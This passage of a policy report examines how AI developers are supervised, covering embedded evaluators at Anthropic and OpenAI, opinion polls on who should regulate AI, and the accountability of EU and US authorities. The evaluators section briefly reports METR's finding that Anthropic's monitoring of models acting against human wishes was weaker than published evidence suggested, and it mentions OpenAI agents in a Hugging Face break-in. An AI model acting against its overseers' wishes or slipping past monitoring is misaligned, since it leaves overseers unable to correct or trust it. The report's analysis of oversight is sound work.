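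Courts hearing so many separate suits could also reach inconsistent results. One might order OpenAI to verify users' ages while another approves a settlement that doesn't require it. As with state rules on training, the strictest order could end up applying everywhere. No court has decided any of these cases, and it is too early to say whether the suits have made ChatGPT safer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

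Private evaluators now have closer access to some developers than any government supervisor is known to have. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

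These evaluators answer to their own organisations. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, although the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A bank examiner has a stronger position, because the law guarantees access to the bank and the examiner's employer can order the bank to change. METR can only advise the company and tell the public, and its access depends on an agreement with the company.

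METR has nevertheless published criticism. On 20 October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A supervisor in Brussels who read only the published report would have missed these examples, which shows how closeness to a developer can help.

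METR also responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its first general questions, METR published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved. OpenAI had allowed the investigation, whereas a company facing a possible fine may be less open with a regulator. Private evaluators have this advantage only as long as companies expect cooperation to do them little harm.

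The embedded evaluators could therefore give a distant supervisor some of the local knowledge it lacks, if they are allowed to share it. At present a government sees what they publish, after any redactions, and has no general right to the rest. One remedy is in the AI Act, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission could choose people who already know the company well, although they might hesitate to report findings that would lose them their position there.

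Another difficulty is that there are few evaluators. METR works inside both companies, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the Commission's scientific panel. An organisation that sees several developers can compare their practices, which a company's own staff cannot do. But if governments, companies and the public all rely on the same few dozen specialists, they could all miss a mistake in the specialists' methods. A supervisor with its own technical staff would be more likely to catch it.

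## Public consent and accountability

A supervisor with skilled staff and strong powers can still lack legitimacy. People usually accept an authority because they have a say in what it does, by voting for its leaders or for the politicians who appoint them, or because they like its results, such as banks that do not need rescuing.

### A say in decisions and good results

The European Central Bank's takeover of large-bank supervision shows how central supervision can be less accountable to voters but better at preventing failures. The ECB was stricter with large banks than German supervisors had been, which probably made expensive failures less likely. But German firms that relied on those banks had slightly fewer employees afterward than firms whose banks stayed under national supervision. Workers who lost their jobs this way could vote against the German government but could not vote out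 the ECB's supervisors.

Central supervision also gives a say to people who had none. If California alone supervised OpenAI, only Californians would have a vote. About one American in nine lives in California, so under a federal supervisor Californians would lose most of their influence and everyone else would gain a little.

Voters also gain little from controlling a weak supervisor. Malta elects 6 of the European Parliament's 720 members, so Maltese voters hardly influence the European Commission. They could control a Maltese supervisor completely, but a developer would probably leave the Maltese market rather than change a model to suit half a million people.

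Good results do not excuse unfair procedures. The US government may have been right about the danger when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but the company still had reason to object that it got no due process.

### Whom people trust

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, according to Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The survey sampled 28,333 adults outside the United States, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and about 3,600 in the United States, according to Mahoning Matters, a local news site.

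Europeans who trust one level of government often trust the other. In Germany and the Netherlands, about two-thirds of people or more trusted their own country, and around seven in ten trusted the EU. In Greece, only 22% trusted their own country, and around four in ten trusted the EU. Greeks trusted the EU more than their own country, but much less than Germans trusted it. Distrust of a national government therefore does not by itself make people welcome a central supervisor.

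People can also trust a regulator they have no vote over. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). A different survey in Stanford University's AI Index put Americans' trust in their government at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

Much of this trust depends on party. In Germany, 43% of people who support the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those who don't. In the United States, the gap between the parties reversed after the presidency changed hands. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Apparent support for federal or state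 supervision in a poll may therefore partly reflect opinions of the current president.

Many Americans would prefer that someone outside government oversee AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by a progressive polling group, respondents could choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency by 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21% each. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Congress and the president together had 35%, more than the states.

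### How wording changes the answer

American polls seem to contradict each other on whether federal law should displace state AI laws. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran for the technology industry group, found that a large majority favored a single national policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, from a conservative group that opposes federal preemption, found three-to-one opposition to blocking state rules. The institute's earlier survey of 763 people, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), found the same margin in June 2025.

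Three polls from 2026 fall between these results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a university research centre, YouGov's poll (2026) from a commercial pollster, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) from a think tank concerned about the risks of AI.

| Poll | Sample | Choice | Federal side | State side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
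| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | One national policy, or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Voters, through YouGov | Block state rules through "a military spending bill" | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Which level should "take the lead" | 52% | 15% | 33% |
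| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | The federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws" | 31% | 40% | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Bar state rules, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them indefinitely | 16% | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely | 14% |

Leaving out undecided respondents removes some of the disagreement between the polls. Among people in the Annenberg poll who chose a level of government, 78% chose the federal government, slightly more than the 71% in TechNet's industry poll. TechNet gave people no way to say they were unsure, so its figure probably includes many who had no firm view.

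The verb in the poll question matters even more. In the YouGov poll, only 44% of respondents with an opinion supported "blocking" the states. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, which also mentioned a military spending bill, the figure was 25%. Some people may have objected to putting AI policy in a military bill rather than to preemption itself, but the two polls also differed in date and sample.

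TechNet asked its question before and after people heard a series of statements that mostly favoured a national standard. Several of the statements mentioned that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills. Support rose only from 71% to 75%, so the options in the question seem to have influenced people's answers more than the arguments did.

The AI Policy Institute stresses that 70% want states to keep some authority, at least for now, but the same result shows that 66% would either bar state rules immediately or allow them only until Congress acts. The question also did not cover whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans with an opinion want the federal government to lead but do not want it to stop the states before it has rules of its own.

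### What the polls leave out

None of these polls asked who should inspect AI companies, as distinct from who should write their rules or sue them. A person who told YouGov that states should keep their laws might still prefer federal inspectors.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came closest to asking about supervision. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit programs and make companies fix problems. But the questions were about AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare, and "the government" could have meant federal or state government.

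People may also want oversight without trusting those who would provide it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party would do better.

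A poll also cannot show whether a supervisor deserves trust. Hardly anyone has dealt with an AI supervisor, so respondents are mostly judging governments they already know. The law on who can question, dismiss or overrule a supervisor is better evidence of whether it will have to answer for its mistakes.

### Who can overrule a supervisor

The table compares four authorities that supervise banks or AI developers, or that might do so.

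| Authority | Who chooses its leaders | Who can direct it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB bank supervision | The ECB proposes a chair, the European Parliament approves, and EU governments appoint | Nobody outside the ECB | EU courts |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission | EU courts |
| A regulator in the US Commerce Department | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | The president | Federal courts, or Congress by passing a law |
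| California's attorney general | California's voters | Mostly nobody between elections | The judge in each case |

The ECB is the most independent of the four. EU law forbids its supervisors from taking instructions from governments or other EU institutions. In return, the ECB must publish an annual report on supervision, and the chair of its Supervisory Board must answer questions from the European Parliament, in public hearings and in writing. The chair can also discuss confidential matters with the leaders of the Parliament's responsible committee. National parliaments can also invite the chair to speak, but neither they nor the European Parliament can change a decision about a bank.

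Parliament can therefore try to persuade the ECB but cannot give it orders. *Bank supervision between risk reduction and economic renewal*, a study of policy during the Covid pandemic, says that Parliament used its hearings to press the ECB to do more about unemployment by supporting banks. The rules did become looser for a time, but the study concludes that the ECB and the Commission kept their basic focus on reducing risk. The ECB's independence protected it from pressure to be lenient, but such independence would also protect a supervisor from justified criticism.

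The ECB's independence also caused a dispute with the European Court of Auditors. During the auditors' first review of its bank supervision, the ECB withheld many documents. It cited a rule that limits the auditors to examining how efficiently the ECB manages its operations, but the auditors said they needed the documents even for that. Moving supervision to the ECB had already reduced outside scrutiny, because some national audit offices had been able to examine their own country's supervision of large banks, and no EU auditor had equally broad powers over the ECB. The two sides agreed on terms for sharing information in 2019, and in their 2023 audit the auditors could study the ECB's treatment of a sample of ten banks. A law that creates a central AI supervisor could avoid a similar five-year dispute by giving auditors access from the start.

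The AI Office is easier to control because it is part of the Commission. The EU's auditors can examine it without the special limit that protects the ECB, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine the office recommends. The European Parliament can force the entire Commission to resign, but only with a two-thirds majority, and it cannot dismiss the officials who run the AI Office. This power is poorly suited to correcting one bad decision about a model. The Commission's political leaders can change the office's priorities much more easily, including for trade reasons.

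A regulator inside the US Commerce Department would have the most direct link to a national election. Voters choose the president, who can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time and so can change federal supervision quickly. In 2025 the administration moved towards fewer AI rules. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump was considering a government review of models before their release. On 2 June he signed an order that modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. Ten days later his administration restricted Fable 5. Congress passed no new law in the meantime.

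Congress would struggle to make such a regulator as independent as the ECB. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the sole director of a powerful agency. The main bills before Congress would instead put the regulator inside a department the president controls.

California's attorney general answers directly to voters and does not need the president's approval to sue. But only Californians can vote for the attorney general, and some of them work for the AI developers. The attorney general also has to convince a judge, which protects developers from arbitrary orders better than an election does.

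### Why the EU cannot simply create an independent AI regulator

An EU agency outside the Commission could be further removed from trade disputes, but a 1958 judgment limits how much power EU lawmakers can give it. The authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market had let two private bodies run a scrap metal subsidy scheme, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill from the scheme. The Court of Justice ruled that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that courts can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy. Otherwise, people would make political decisions for which the treaties had made someone else responsible.

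This "Meroni doctrine" does not prevent the ECB from supervising banks, because the EU treaties allow governments to give it that task. The treaties contain no similar provision for an AI agency, and adding one would require every member state to ratify a treaty change.

The court has become more flexible. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain bets on falling share prices in an emergency, even though the regulator is an agency. The law set out when the regulator could act, what it had to consider and whom it had to consult, and each ban was temporary.

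An AI agency could probably demand documents and test models against published standards on similar terms. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model would be harder to defend. There is no accepted measure of a model's danger, so the agency would have to weigh uncertain harm against the model's benefits, which looks like the wide discretion the court ruled out. Lawmakers could specify exactly which test results justify withdrawal, but the criteria would soon be out of date.

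The EU already has a more practical solution for failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up a plan for closing or rescuing a bank, and the Commission has 24 hours to approve or object to it. In some cases, national governments must also decide within that time. An AI agency could likewise propose an emergency order and leave the final decision to the Commission, so politicians could still block the order but would have to do so openly.

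This would resemble the mixed arrangement that Novelli and colleagues prefer, in which agencies work alongside a Commission department. They note that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the department responsible for their field. An agency might therefore be less independent in practice than its legal status suggests, particularly if it depends on the Commission for money and approval of its most important decisions.

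### One point of failure or many people to blame

One argument against central supervision is that a single political decision could disable it everywhere. A president could tell a federal regulator to ignore a risk, or the Commission could delay a case to protect a trade deal. Local supervisors answer to different politicians, who are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once. American experience supports this. Federal policy on AI changed direction within a year, while state laws on incident reporting stayed in force. Earlier, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, was lenient for years.

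Defenders of central supervision reply that when several supervisors share responsibility, each can blame another. In the data protection cases about Meta, the Irish authority and the European board spent two years arguing over whether Ireland had to investigate further. Italy, Ireland and the other authorities have still not produced a valid decision on ChatGPT's launch. Companies benefit because they can tell one authority that another is in charge.

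A central government can obscure who is responsible. In August 2026, US senators had to ask which federal agencies and officials were deciding whether companies could release AI models. A single supervisor makes responsibility clearer only if the law names it and requires it to publish its decisions.

Having several supervisors protects against political failure only if each can act alone. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI changed the product within weeks. In the Meta cases, other countries had little such protection because they had to wait for Ireland to investigate. Member states have the same problem under the AI Act when a general-purpose model poses a danger, since they can ask the Commission to act but cannot act in its place if it refuses.

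A second supervisor also needs to know what happens inside the companies. California can sue OpenAI if federal officials do nothing, but it has no inspectors there, so it may learn of a failure only after the harm has become public. States would be a better safeguard if they could read federal inspection reports, although companies would have to trust more officials with their secrets. Sharing the reports would also make it harder for either level of government to claim later that it had not known of a problem.
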